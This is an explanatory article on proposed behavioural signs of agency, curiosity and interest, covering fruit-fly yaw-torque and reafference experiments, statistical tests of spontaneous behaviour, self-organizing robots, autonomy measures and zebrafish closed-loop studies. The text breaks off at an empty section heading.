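# Behavioural signs of agency, curiosity and interest in animals and artificial systems

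## What is the proposed sign, and what would it be a sign of?

Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely undergo or pass on causes. Accounts differ on what more it requires. A stone rolling downhill clearly lacks it and an adult who gets up to shut a window has it, but insects, newborn babies and robots are harder to place. Some biologists and roboticists have looked for a mark of agency in behaviour. One candidate, called "the sign" here, has two parts. The system acts spontaneously, meaning that no current outside stimulus explains what it does or when. It then compares the sensory feedback from its action with the feedback it expected. A reaction, such as a knee jerk, is different because a current stimulus triggers it. Researchers have looked for the sign in flies, fish, bees, birds, monkeys and human infants, and engineers have built machines that show it. Some of these researchers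 and engineers also take it as a mark of curiosity.

### A fly that turns by itself

Much of the idea comes from work on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* that the German neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg and his colleague Reinhard Wolf began in Würzburg in the 1970s. The experimenter glues a fly to a holder, so that it beats its wings but goes nowhere, and a meter records its yaw torque, the twisting force with which it tries to turn left or right. In one version, which Brembs (2008), in *The Importance of Being Active*, describes, the fly hangs inside a cylinder with even lighting and no pattern on the wall. Nothing in view changes. The torque varies anyway, with slow drifts and, on top of them, brief bursts that correspond to the abrupt turns a free fly makes in the air. (Whether this variation is more than noise is a statistical question with a literature of its own.)

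The fly can't see a blank wall move, so the other half of the sign needs a different set-up. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, put a vertical black stripe on the cylinder and let the fly's torque drive a motor that turned the cylinder. When the fly tried to turn right, the stripe moved left, as it would have in a real turn. This is called a closed loop because the animal's actions change what it senses, which they don't do in an open loop.

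One burst of torque moved the scene by roughly 30 degrees, and the fly did not counteract that movement. The experimenters then interfered for 200 milliseconds at a time, in the middle of a burst. The burst kept its shape if they froze the stripe or pushed it about twice as far as the fly alone would have moved it. But if they pushed the stripe the opposite way, the fly usually turned hard and brought it back to about where it had been.

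Heisenberg and Wolf wanted to distinguish a fly's actions from its responses without appealing to "free will", a phrase earlier observers of hoverflies had used. They suggested two functional criteria for active behaviour, which together come close to the proposed sign. The first is that the behaviour is partly unpredictable. They had found no way to trigger a burst reliably at a chosen moment. The second is that the animal treats the sensory effects of its own movement differently from other sensory input.

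### Reafference and the comparator

The vocabulary for the second criterion comes from *Das Reafferenzprinzip* ("The Reafference Principle"), a 1950 paper by the German physiologists von Holst and Mittelstaedt. They called sensory change that an animal's own action causes reafference, and sensory change that outside events cause exafference. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, quote von Holst's example of a tree branch. If I shake the branch, receptors in my skin and joints produce a reafference, but if I rest my hand on a branch that the wind is shaking, the same receptors produce an exafference. Most sense organs deliver both kinds of sensory change.

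Von Holst and Mittelstaedt's best-known subject was *Eristalis*, a hoverfly, walking inside a drum with vertical black and white stripes. When the drum turned, the fly turned with it. This reflex, the optomotor response, normally keeps an insect on course, since a scene that swings left usually means the insect has drifted right. But the fly also turned freely when the drum stood still, which is puzzling because its own turn sweeps the stripes across its eyes much as a turning drum does, and the reflex should have turned it back.

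To test whether the fly is blind while it turns, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated its head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes. The fly then spun round and round as soon as it moved by itself. Visual input was evidently still getting through during the turn and driving the reflex the wrong way.

They proposed that the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, the efference copy, and uses it to cancel the reafference, so that only exafference goes on to higher centres. In the same year the American neurobiologist Roger Sperry, who had inverted the eyes of fish, arrived at a similar idea and coined the term corollary discharge: an internal signal that tracks a motor command and its predicted sensory effects. Later theorists divided the work between two parts. A forward model predicts the sensory result of a motor command, and a comparator takes the difference:

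error = actual feedback − predicted feedback

In a made-up example, a fly in the drum turns right at 50 degrees per second. With rightward scene motion counted as positive, it should see the scene move at −50. If it does, the error (seen minus expected motion) is zero and the reflex corrects nothing. If a puff of air turns the fly right by another 20, the scene moves at −70, the error is −20, and the reflex turns the fly left to undo the puff without cancelling the intended turn. With its head rotated, the fly sees the scene move at +50 instead, so the error is 50 − (−50) = 100. The reflex responds as if the scene were moving quickly to the right and turns the fly further right, which increases the error and makes the fly spin.

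A simpler model also explains the result. Heisenberg and Wolf recount that Mittelstaedt himself pointed this out in 1951. Suppose the fly has no copy and no prediction, only an urge to turn added to the ordinary reflex. Let the urge alone produce a turning speed *c*, and let the reflex oppose any motion of the scene with strength *g*. With the drum at rest, the fly's speed *v* settles where *v* = *c* − *gv*, which gives *v* = *c*/(1 + *g*). The fly turns, but more slowly than the urge alone would make it. Rotating the head flips the sign of the reflex, so that *v* = *c* + *gv*. If *g* is 1 or more, no steady speed exists and the fly turns faster and faster. The simpler model therefore accounts for both of the 1950 observations without the fly comparing anything with an expectation.

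The fruit fly seems to do more than add urge and reflex. If it only added them, the burst of torque should have changed shape when the scene stopped moving, and it didn't. In *Reafferent control of optomotor yaw torque in Drosophila melanogaster*, Heisenberg and Wolf (1988) used better equipment and found that flies responded to displacements as small as 0.1 degrees against the expected direction, and took less than 100 milliseconds to tell reafferent from exafferent motion. In the house fly, however, earlier experimenters had found that simple addition accounted for the data. Two insects with similar torque recordings may therefore differ in whether they compare expected with actual motion.

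Even in *Drosophila* the comparison looks cruder than a subtraction. When the experimenters pushed the stripe twice as far as the fly would have moved it, a comparator that subtracted expected from actual motion would have registered an error of about 30 degrees, but the flies carried on as before. Heisenberg and Wolf instead proposed a gate, in which the command to turn right blocks the visual pathway for leftward motion of the scene and leaves the pathway for rightward motion open. On that account, the fly expects the scene to move in a particular direction but not by a particular amount. Whether such a gate counts as a comparison is partly a matter of taste, but anyone who relies on the sign has to decide, because a gate is much easier to build than a forward model.

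Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, point out that reafference is nearly unavoidable for anything that moves, and they treat corollary discharge as a separate mechanism that evolved later. Bacteria, for example, swim and use the resulting changes in what they sense to detect a chemical gradient, which requires no copy of a command. Showing that an animal uses feedback from its own movement therefore does not establish the second half of the sign.

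The other caution is that a small error indicates only that the feedback was predictable, not that the system produced it. A forward model learns whatever reliably follows a command. Wilkins and Stathis discuss a two-legged robot whose forward model learned on flat ground, and its predictions came to include the pull of gravity, which the robot doesn't cause. They avoid this problem by defining the reafferent effect of an action as the average of what the agent observes after that action, minus the average of what it would have observed after doing nothing. A system that could estimate this second average would have some information about its own causal contribution, but the gate in the fly doesn't obviously provide such an estimate.

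### Initiated activity and expected outcomes

Heisenberg drew a broader conclusion from the fly work than the one about reafference. Fly vision research at the time belonged to a successful tradition that treated the brain as a device for turning inputs into outputs. Researchers opened the loop, presented a stimulus, recorded the fly's torque, and tried to build a control model that could predict the response to any new stimulus. They treated spontaneous variation as noise added to the response. This was one form of the stimulus-response view that dominated much of twentieth-century psychology and neuroscience.

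Heisenberg reversed the order of stimulus and response. On his account, as Brembs presents it, the animal first generates activity, then registers how that activity changes its sensory input, and uses the result to control its surroundings. He called the first step initiating activity. In *Outcome learning, outcome expectations, and intentionality in Drosophila*, Heisenberg (2015) claims that animals act because of the effects that their actions will have. Read literally, that would be causation running backwards, so the cause is presumably a present expectation based on past outcomes. On this view, a fixed response to a stimulus is a special case in which the animal keeps the link between the two while the outcome is good, and may loosen it when the outcome gets worse.

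The most striking evidence for this comes from reversing the loop, so that when the fly tries to turn left, it sees the scene move as if it were turning right. The optomotor reflex then increases the apparent rotation instead of correcting it. In the 1988 experiments, the first 0.1-degree step was usually enough to set off a runaway spin. A fly with only a fixed reflex would keep spinning, but Brembs reports that normal flies eventually learned to steer with the opposite turns and hold the scene steady. Flies also avoid flight directions in which the experimenter adds visual motion they can't control, which suggests that control itself has some value for them.

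Batsching, Wolf and Heisenberg (2016), in *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies*, applied the same idea to helplessness. They compared flies that could control a series of shocks with partners that received the shocks but could not control them. The two groups came to differ in how often they paused and how quickly they tried to escape. The experimenters infer that each fly measures the outcome of its action and changes how often it responds when the outcome differs from what it expected. The helpless flies also walked more slowly and learned less well, but the experimenters concede that they cannot conclusively prove that lack of control caused these further effects.

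In this literature, "expectation" can mean a prediction of what the animal will sense, which the comparator needs, or an estimate of how good an outcome will be, which is needed to select actions by their outcomes. Gerber and Hendel (2006), in *Outcome expectations drive learned behaviour in larval Drosophila*, studied the second kind. Fly larvae that had learned to associate an odour with something good tracked it down only when doing so offered an improvement on their current situation. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, found that adult flies divide their choices between options in proportion to the rewards received, and traced this to a learning rule that computes expected reward. Neither study examined the cancelling of reafference. A fly could predict perfectly how the stripe will move without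 caring where it ends up, so evidence for the sign supports only part of Heisenberg's proposal.

### Agency, sense of agency, curiosity and interest

Heisenberg and Wolf wrote of the fly's responses that "as actions the responses are experiments". This description helps explain why people connect the sign with curiosity, since an inquisitive creature tries things and checks the results. But at least four different things might produce the pattern, and they can occur separately.

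Agency itself is the least demanding. A sense of agency is a system's experience or representation of itself as the cause of an event. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected crossing button may feel that she changed the light when it changes. She then has a sense of agency over the light but no influence on it. Conversely, a chess program that picks moves because they lead towards a win is an agent on some lenient accounts, but its data describe only positions on a board and don't represent the program as the cause of a change. One influential theory holds that people feel they caused an event when the comparator's error is close to zero. If that theory were right (it has well-known difficulties), the second half of the sign would be fairly direct evidence about the sense of agency. But the theory is about people, and applying it to flies requires a further argument.

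Curiosity is motivation to gain information for its own sake. Someone driving home by the usual road is acting, and continually checks the feedback from the steering wheel, without being curious about the road. A paralysed patient who can't move may badly want to know how a story on the radio ends, but no test that starts from spontaneous movement will detect that curiosity. Interest is sustained or repeated engagement with something, where outside reward doesn't explain the engagement. A child who asks for the same bedtime story again and again is interested in it but has almost nothing left to learn from it. Someone who looks up the height of a mountain and never thinks about mountains again was briefly curious but not interested.

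The behaviour of the fly on the torque meter is quite good evidence of agency, on a thin account of agency, but weaker evidence of curiosity or interest. To show curiosity, the fly would need to seek out situations where it can learn something, and preferably give something up to reach them. In these experiments, it uses the visual comparison to hold a course. To show interest, it would need to stay engaged with something or return to it.

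### How much a positive result should count

The disagreement about the sign is partly about definitions. When Heisenberg and Wolf offered criteria for active behaviour, they were partly deciding how to use the word "action". If "agency" means only meeting those criteria, then a fly that meets them has agency by definition, and there is nothing left to infer. The behaviour can be evidence of agency only if agency is something that could be missing even when the behaviour is present.

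On that reading what matters is how often agents pass compared with how often non-agents pass. The ratio of the two rates is the likelihood ratio, and it tells an observer how far to shift:

odds of agency after a pass = odds before × (share of agents that pass ÷ share of non-agents that pass)

Suppose that 90% of agents and 60% of non-agents pass a test for the sign. (These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rates.) An agent is then 1.5 times as likely to pass as a non-agent, which is the test's likelihood ratio. Suppose also that an observer gives an unfamiliar system a 20% chance of being an agent. Of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be agents, of which 180 would pass, and 800 would be non-agents, of which 480 would pass. Agents would therefore account for 180 of the 660 passes, or about 27%. A pass raises the observer's estimate by only seven percentage points,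 even though 90% of agents pass, because most non-agents pass too.

Making the test easier for real agents hardly helps, since even if every agent passed, the probability of agency after a pass would rise only from 27% to 29%. It helps much more to make the test harder for non-agents. If only 5% of them passed, the ratio would be 18 and the probability would rise to about 82%. This is why simple devices that reproduce the behaviour matter so much. In the original test, a failure is also stronger evidence against agency than a pass is for it, since a failure lowers the probability from 20% to about 6%.

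Repeating a weak test adds little evidence. A device that passes because of how its maker wired it will pass every time, so we learn almost nothing more from a hundred passes than from one. Passing a different test adds more evidence if that test excludes systems that could pass the first without having agency, curiosity or interest.

The 60% also depends on which non-agents the observer has in mind. Among stones and clouds, the pass rate is practically zero, so a pass would be overwhelming evidence. Among robots whose designers gave them a random movement generator and a forward model, the pass rate is close to 100%, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and a pass provides essentially no evidence. For a wild insect, the relevant alternatives are simpler mechanisms that evolution might plausibly have produced, such as Mittelstaedt's urge plus reflex. The observer also needs a separate calculation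 for each of sense of agency, curiosity and interest, because a system that lacks one of these may still pass because it has the others.

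## How can an observer tell that an action was spontaneous?

An action is called spontaneous when no current stimulus explains it. Nobody can check every stimulus, so experimenters usually remove the ones known to matter and see whether the behaviour continues. The tethered fly passes this test because its torque keeps varying even when it faces a blank wall. But a lamp with a loose wire also flickers unprompted. If the fly's turns are faults of the same kind, the first half of the sign is very weak evidence, since most imperfect machines would show it.

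### Flies with nothing to react to

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, investigated whether the variation in a fly's turns is just noise. Under what they call the robot hypothesis, the brain turns inputs into outputs, and the variation is noise. The alternative is that part of the brain, an "initiator", generates the variation.

Researchers recorded 39 fruit flies for 30 minutes each, 13 in each of three visual conditions. The open-loop group flew inside a blank, evenly lit cylinder. The second group could rotate a cylinder with one black stripe on it. Flies are known to turn in response to such stripes, so this group served as a comparison in which the flies had something to react to. The third group could rotate a cylinder covered in a uniform pattern of dashes, which let them hold a straight course but gave them nothing to aim at.

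The main data were the intervals between successive bursts of torque, a sensible measure because spontaneity is partly about timing. The team left out any fly that produced fewer than 300 bursts.

### Ruling out kinds of noise

The simplest noise is a Poisson process, in which a burst is equally likely at every moment regardless of what came before, like the clicks of a Geiger counter near a steady source. The team generated artificial Poisson series to match the open-loop flies. They applied a test for random number generators, which treats each run of three intervals as a point in space and computes an average over successive points. For a random series, this average approaches a known value. The averages for all three groups of flies were further from that value than those for the artificial series (p < 0.0007 overall, p < 0.03 for each group). The flies also had more long gaps between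 bursts than a Poisson process would produce.

Perhaps the rate of turning varies. A fly might turn often when agitated and rarely when calm, with its agitation changing at random. This would be a Cox process, where one random process sets the rate for another. Cox series based on the open-loop flies' turning rates reproduced the excess of long gaps between turns. For both the flies and the Cox series, the number of gaps of length *l* fell roughly as *l*^(−μ), with μ between 1 and 3. Biologists have found this pattern, a Lévy distribution, in many searching animals, and it can be an efficient way to look for scattered food. But a Cox process produces the pattern without any search, so the pattern alone is poor evidence of a search strategy.

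The order of the intervals did distinguish the flies from the Cox series. Shuffling a fly's intervals changes their order but not their lengths. For each fly, the team measured how the sequence fills space when plotted against its own recent past, and compared the result with 1,000 shuffled versions. Shuffling rarely reproduced the flies' values, whereas for the Cox series the order made no detectable difference (p < 0.0001 overall, p < 0.02 for each fly group against Cox). The length of a fly's interval therefore depends partly on earlier intervals, which rules out any process without memory.

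This does not exclude a random process whose rate drifts slowly. In the simulated Cox process, each rate was independent of the previous one, but a fly whose rate drifted, perhaps because it got tired over the half hour, could also produce intervals whose order matters. Maye and colleagues partly addressed this by simulating a branched Poisson process, a cascade of ten random processes in which each drives the rate of the next through a filter, so that events have lingering effects. They then measured how quickly the running total of the intervals strays from its expected course. For independent intervals, the typical deviation grows as *t*^α with α = ½. All three fly groups differed from ½ (p < 0.001). The cascade did not differ detectably from ½ with a linear filter. With a nonlinear filter it did (p < 0.04), but its α was still smaller than that of the open-loop flies (p < 0.005).

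In the last test, the team used half of each series to predict the other half, first with a single linear rule and then with rules that gave more weight to past stretches resembling the present one. If the extra weighting improves the forecast, the process is probably nonlinear. The weighting improved the interval forecasts consistently but only slightly, and they were poor overall. Forecasts of the raw torque trace were much better and improved more. The team concluded that the results exclude all essentially random models, even those with memory.

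That seems too strong as a claim about when flies turn. The raw trace includes the stereotyped shape of each burst, and the rest of a burst is easier to forecast than the next one. The evidence about timing comes from the intervals, where the result was weak.

Nerve cells are nonlinear, so the team also checked whether any nonlinear controller would give the same result. They simulated a fly with three coupled oscillators. One activated the other two, which inhibited each other and produced left and right torque. When the team tuned this model until its trace looked like a fly's, the nonlinear signature disappeared. Making the oscillators unstable produced the signature, but the trace no longer looked like a fly's. They inferred that the fly's circuits must be unstable, although the failure of one hand-tuned model is fairly weak evidence for this.

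Overall, the experiment makes it unlikely that memoryless noise alone produces the turns. It doesn't provide a statistical test for spontaneity, because the flies with a stripe to react to also departed from the Poisson series, from their own shuffled data and from α = ½. The evidence for spontaneity comes from the empty arena, and the statistics concern what kind of process is at work once outside causes are gone. (The arena wasn't perfectly empty either. The team did not control sounds, which they took to be unrelated to the flies' behaviour.)

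### Does the brain control how much behaviour varies?

Björn Brembs, who designed the 2007 experiment, later argued in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010) that variability is an adaptive trait. He starts with predators that exploit fixed responses. Many fish dart away from a sudden change in pressure. The tentacled snake triggers this response with a part of its body further back than its head, and the fish darts into its mouth. Painted redstarts, which hunt on the ground, startle camouflaged flies into jumping and catch them against the bright sky. Cockroaches are harder to exploit because they run away from a puff of air at unpredictable angles.

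Brembs concludes that predictability can never be an evolutionarily stable strategy. His examples support a weaker claim, since the fish and flies still have these predictable responses, presumably because they usually work. Brembs himself describes a trade-off between efficiency and unpredictability.

The better evidence for control is that the amount of variability changes with circumstances. Most animals vary their behaviour more in new situations. If an experimenter heats a tethered fly whenever it tries to turn left, the fly narrows its range of turns. The sea snail *Aplysia* can learn to make its irregular feeding movements regular. When researchers silenced some of the neurons in the ellipsoid body, a structure deep in the fly's brain, the timing of the fly's walking lost its power-law pattern. This would be odd if the pattern were just accumulated error from all over the nervous system.

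Still, controlling how much behaviour varies is different from choosing a particular action. A radio's volume knob, for example, makes static louder or quieter without determining any single crackle. Brembs thinks that unstable circuits amplify tiny disturbances, whether thermal or quantum, into large differences in behaviour. If so, the brain sets the amplification, but noise may help determine which way the fly turns.

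*Embrace the uncertainty* (Brembs, 2025) adds that an animal's behaviour must vary for it to learn which changes are its own doing. An animal that moved only when the scene moved would always experience the two together, so it needs some movements that are independent of outside stimuli.

### Unpredictable systems that follow fixed rules

Even if an unstable process inside the fly produces its turns, that doesn't show that the fly initiates them. Maye and colleagues allow that the underlying processes "may very well be deterministic", because a fixed rule can produce output that nobody can predict. If each step doubles the difference between two nearly identical states, a difference of one thousandth of the full range grows to the full range in ten steps. An observer who knows the starting state to three decimal places will soon be unable to make useful forecasts.

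The fly's turns can be spontaneous even if they are deterministic, since a fixed rule inside the fly is not an outside stimulus. But few people would say that a double pendulum initiates its swings, even though, once released, it also moves unpredictably without an outside stimulus and its motion would presumably show a nonlinear signature too.

It's also unclear whether spontaneous behaviour should be attributed to the whole animal. Brembs (2013), in *Invertebrate behavior*, describes work by Nargeot and Simmers on isolated ganglia of *Aplysia*, which are clusters of nerve cells removed from the animal. He says these ganglia make "spontaneous decisions". If part of a nervous system can do this alone, attributing the behaviour to the animal requires further evidence, for example that its timing depends on what the animal needs or remembers.

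Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors*, simulated robots that make the problem concrete. The robots have no task, and no random number generator chooses their movements. A fixed rule continually adjusts the controller to increase the predictive information in the robot's sensor readings. In its simplest form, this is

predictive information = H(next reading) − H(next reading | current reading)

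where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the bar means "given". A robot that lies still scores low because its readings hardly vary. One that thrashes about at random also scores low, because the current reading says little about the next. The rule favours movement that is varied but predictable from one moment to the next. (The robots use an approximation based on a very short stretch of recent readings, because their behaviour never settles down.)

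The rule amplifies small fluctuations until one pattern of movement breaks down and another replaces it. One robot, a ring with 18 motorised joints, each with its own single-neuron controller, began to roll, climbed over an obstacle and reversed when it hit a wall. It stopped when the experimenters switched the rule off. They also tested a humanoid robot in separate settings, including on flat ground, hanging from a bungee cord, with its hands attached to a high bar, and after being dropped into a pit. It developed different movements in each setting, and patterns would appear, repeat for a while and vanish. The experimenters varied the runs only by slightly changing the robot's starting pose, and they write that the exact source of the variation appears "indecipherable" to an observer.

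This is true only for an outside observer. Someone with the program could rerun it from the same pose and get the same movements. Whether a movement is unpredictable therefore depends on what the observer knows, but that knowledge presumably has no bearing on whether the robot initiated it.

Martius and colleagues also reject the common association between autonomy and chance. They argue that a random number generator would make a robot less autonomous, because its variation would come from outside its own dynamics. Engineers chose the robot's rule, but it's hard to see why that should make the robot less autonomous than the fly, whose circuits were shaped by evolution.

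The robots are an imperfect counterexample to the argument from the fly data because their rule uses feedback from their own joints, while the open-loop flies had no visual feedback from their turns. Martius and colleagues also did not apply the fly tests to the robots. The simulations still show that a very small controller is enough to produce varied, organised behaviour with no obvious source.

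### When noise picks the moment

Research on people suggests that noise may determine the timing of actions that they clearly initiate. This suggests that the 2007 study, which treated noise as the main alternative to initiation by the brain, was partly mistaken to contrast the two.

When someone moves a finger at a moment of their own choosing, electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow build-up of voltage, the readiness potential, which can begin a second or more beforehand. Researchers had generally assumed that this was the brain preparing to move. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a different explanation. In their model, activity in the motor system changes as follows:

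change in activity = drift − leak × activity + noise

A movement begins when activity reaches a threshold. With made-up values of 0.1 for the drift and 0.5 for the leak, activity would hover around 0.2, where the drift and the leak cancel out. If the threshold is 0.3, the person moves only when noise pushes activity over it.

Volunteers watched a clock dial and pressed a button whenever they felt like it, without planning the moment. Researchers modelled each press as starting when fluctuating brain activity reached a threshold. They chose the model's parameters to fit how long people waited, and the same parameters then closely reproduced the average readiness potential (r² = 0.96), which is the build-up of brain activity before a movement. In the model, this build-up is largely a result of selection, because researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards,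 which leaves out the fluctuations that never reached the threshold.

In a second experiment, the volunteers heard clicks at unpredictable times and had to press immediately after each one. If activity is always fluctuating, people should respond faster when it is already close to the threshold. In the half second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third (p < 0.005), and the readiness potential is also a shift in the negative direction. The volunteers couldn't have been preparing for a click they didn't expect, and the team excluded trials in which they reported being about to move anyway. Schurger and colleagues say that the readiness potential could reflect undirected fluctuations, but that they have not proved it does.

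If the model is right, the volunteer still initiates the press in a meaningful sense. She agreed to the task and brought her motor system close to the threshold, and noise determined the moment. Finding that noise explains an action's timing therefore doesn't rule out that the agent initiated it. The double pendulum suggests that ruling out noise isn't enough to establish agency either. The fly statistics are evidence about mechanism, and I think they should change an observer's estimate of agency only slightly.

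A slowly drifting threshold could also let noise pass the shuffling test. The team suggested such a threshold as a possible explanation for why the human volunteers' waiting times correlated from one trial to the next, which the basic model doesn't predict. A fly with a drifting threshold could produce gaps whose order matters even if noise triggered every turn.

Brain recordings may distinguish spontaneous from triggered actions that look the same from outside. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, let people choose when to skip ahead while waiting for a target to appear, and in other blocks told them when to skip. They matched how often and when people skipped, so the conditions differed only in what determined the timing. The recordings became more alike from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but more so before the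 self-initiated ones. This method is useful where experimenters can arrange matching triggered actions, which is hard with a fly's torque bursts.

### Scoring a system by its own past

Instead of classifying the noise, an observer can measure how much a system's past helps predict its future, beyond what its environment already predicts. A puppet should score low because its environment determines what it does, and so should a tossed coin, because its earlier tosses don't help predict the next one.

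Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, proposed a measure of this kind:

A = H(next state | environment's history) − H(next state | environment's history and system's current state)

The result is the number of bits that the system's own state adds to the prediction. Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, used regression instead. An observer predicts the system's behaviour from the environment's past, then adds the system's own past and sees how much the errors shrink:

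G = ln(error variance without the system's past ÷ error variance with it)

Seth (2007), in *Measuring autonomy by multivariate autoregressive modelling*, had already tried this on simulated predators and prey.

Here are the first measure's values, in bits, for five made-up systems that are each in the state "left" half the time and "right" the other half.

| System | Uncertainty given the environment | Uncertainty given the environment and the system's own state | A |
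|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, tossed again at each step | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puppet that copies a recorded random signal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fly that repeats its last turn 70% of the time | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Flag in an unrecorded wind that keeps its direction 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Clock that alternates left and right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The coin and the puppet correctly get zero, but the clock gets the highest possible score for a system with two states. An observer who doesn't know where the clock is in its cycle is completely uncertain about its next state, and learning its current state removes all of that uncertainty. Seth's measure has the same problem. If left is −1 and right is +1, the fly scores about 0.17, while a clock with enough jitter to leave an error variance of 0.01 scores about 4.6.

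Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, notes that the second term is zero for any deterministic system, so such a system's score is the uncertainty that remains once the environment is known. Bertschinger (2009), in a research report titled *Autonomy*, found that the measure is closely related to memory, and a clock has just enough memory to determine its next state.

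The flag is a different kind of failure. The wind moves it, but the observer hasn't recorded the wind, so the flag's own position looks informative. Once the observer includes the wind, the score falls to zero. An unnoticed influence on the flies could mislead an observer in the same way, which is why it matters so much that the arena really is constant.

Recording too much can also distort the score. Suppose the clock prints each position on a strip of paper, and the observer counts the paper as part of the environment. The environment's history now predicts the next position perfectly, so the clock's score drops from 1 to 0 although the clock works as before. In an earlier working paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and say that the measure works well when the system can't influence its environment, but that the observer should ignore the environment's history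 when the system fully controls it. Most animals partly control their environment. In a closed loop, for instance, the position of the stripe is partly a record of the fly's own turns.

Sometimes there may be no good way to say how much of a system's behaviour comes from the system and how much from its environment. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) discusses systems whose next state depends jointly on their own state and the environment's. A lamp with a single on-off button is an example. If someone presses the button at random half the time, neither the lamp's current state nor the button presses alone predict whether it will be on next, but together they predict it perfectly.

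Intervening on the system removes some of these problems. Albantakis compares measures based on watching a system with measures based on setting its state and observing what follows. If an experimenter turns the flag by hand, its next position still depends only on the wind, so the flag scores zero even if the experimenter never discovers the wind. The clock keeps its full score because it reliably moves to "right" when someone sets it to "left". It determines its own next state, so a better estimate of how well its past predicts its future won't exclude it. But if someone jams the mechanism, the clock doesn't detect that its hand has failed to move, and it doesn't try anything else.

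## How can an observer tell that feedback is compared with an expectation?

Unlike a jammed clock, a thermostat corrects for disturbances. If someone opens a window and the room cools, it runs the boiler for longer. It does this by acting on the gap between the current temperature and a target, without any expectation about how much the boiler will warm the room. An animal that compensates for disturbed feedback may be doing the same, so the correction alone doesn't show that the animal compares feedback with an expectation.

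A system like the thermostat is a feedback controller, and it works from

error = current reading − target

A predictor instead works from a comparator's error, which depends on what the system has just done. Both errors are small when an action goes well and usually grow when it goes badly, so experimenters change how an animal's actions affect its senses and look for cases where the two hypotheses predict different behaviour.

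| Change | Feedback controller with fixed settings | Predictor that learns from its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Lower gain (each action changes the scene less) | Acts longer or harder while the gain is low, and returns to normal as soon as the gain does | Reacts the same way at first, reacts less as it learns the new gain, and errs the other way when the old gain returns |
| Delay | Overshoots for as long as the delay lasts | Overshoots at first, then less, and errs the other way when the delay ends |
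| Reversal | Enlarges the error with each correction, and runs away | Runs away at first, then may learn to act the opposite way |
| Cut-off | Keeps acting while the error lasts, or until it tires | Registers that its actions have lost their effect, and may stop before it tires |
| Replay of feedback that another animal produced | Responds to each event as the other animal does | Finds that events don't match its actions, and comes to behave differently from the other animal |

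When feedback has lower gain or a delay, the hypotheses' predictions differ only after practice, so a brief disturbance can't distinguish them. A controller with fixed settings couldn't adapt to reversed feedback, so the flies that eventually learned to steer with the opposite turns evidently had something more. But they could have learned this by trying different turns and keeping those that steadied the scene, without predicting anything. Likewise, a controller that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity would improve with practice and show an after-effect, an error in the opposite direction once normal feedback returned.

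### Zebrafish in a virtual current

The most thorough attempt to separate the hypotheses uses zebrafish larvae. A current that carries a larva backwards makes the ground seem to drift forwards, and the larva swims after it, which roughly keeps it in place. In the laboratory, the experimenter fixes the larva's head, leaves its tail free and projects moving stripes. A camera films the tail, and a computer estimates how fast the fish would be swimming:

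drift that the fish sees = stripe speed − gain × estimated swimming speed

A gain of 1 imitates free swimming, and a gain of 0 removes the feedback. *Fish in the matrix* describes two early studies in which larvae changed how they swam when the experimenters switched the gain between high and low. *BonZeb*, which used different equipment, also reports an effect of gain: 16 fish swam in more frequent and longer bursts at a gain of 0.5 than at 1 or 1.5 (p < 0.001). One proposed explanation was that the fish predicts its feedback and works harder when it gets less than it predicted.

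In *A cerebellar internal model calibrates a feedback controller involved in sensorimotor control*, Markov, Petrucco and colleagues (2021) asked whether the immediate reaction needs a prediction. They tested 100 larvae with stripes that moved at 10 millimetres per second for 15 seconds at a time. Larvae swim in bouts of about 350 milliseconds with pauses in between, and the feedback changed at random from one bout to the next, so the fish could not learn a new rule. Some bouts had an altered gain and others had delayed feedback. In one version of the delay, the computer also cancelled any feedback still due when the bout ended. In other bouts, it removed the feedback for one or more of the first four 75-millisecond stretches.

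Bouts were longer when feedback was missing or delayed, and their length increased almost linearly with the delay. Missing feedback lengthened the bout more if it was missing early in the bout, and shortened the following pause more if it was missing late. Delayed feedback lengthened the pause only if it continued after the fish had stopped. Pauses became shorter as the gain fell from 2 to 0.66, but were longer at a gain of 0 than at the normal gain of 1.

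The team then built a controller with no forward model. It adds up the drift over time to give a "sensory drive", and starts a bout when the drive reaches a threshold. A second running total, which the team calls "tiredness", grows with the motor command and eventually ends the bout. Suppose a fish swims at 30 millimetres per second (an invented figure) over stripes moving at 10. At a gain of 1, the scene slides backwards at 20 and the drive falls. At a gain of one third, the scene stands still and adds nothing to the drive. At a gain of 0, the scene keeps drifting forwards at 10 and the drive keeps rising. Bouts are longer at lower gains, even though the controller does not represent how much feedback a swim normally brings.

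Markov and colleagues fitted the controller only to bouts and pauses under normal feedback, but it also reproduced the reactions to all the disturbances, including the long pauses that follow very long bouts at zero gain. This is good evidence for the controller, since a model with eight adjustable parameters could easily have matched normal swimming and failed elsewhere. The immediate reactions can therefore be explained without a forward model, although the fish may still have one. The controller also keeps a record of its own motor commands, but this record works only like tiredness, building up during long bouts and stopping the swimming. Finding such a record in an animal therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the animal predicts feedback.

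The team's argument from the delay in the response is less convincing. The strength of the tail beat began to differ only about 220 milliseconds after the feedback changed, which they take as a sign of a feedback controller. But a predictor also needs the actual feedback before it can detect a mismatch, so the delay fits both hypotheses.

### What changes with practice

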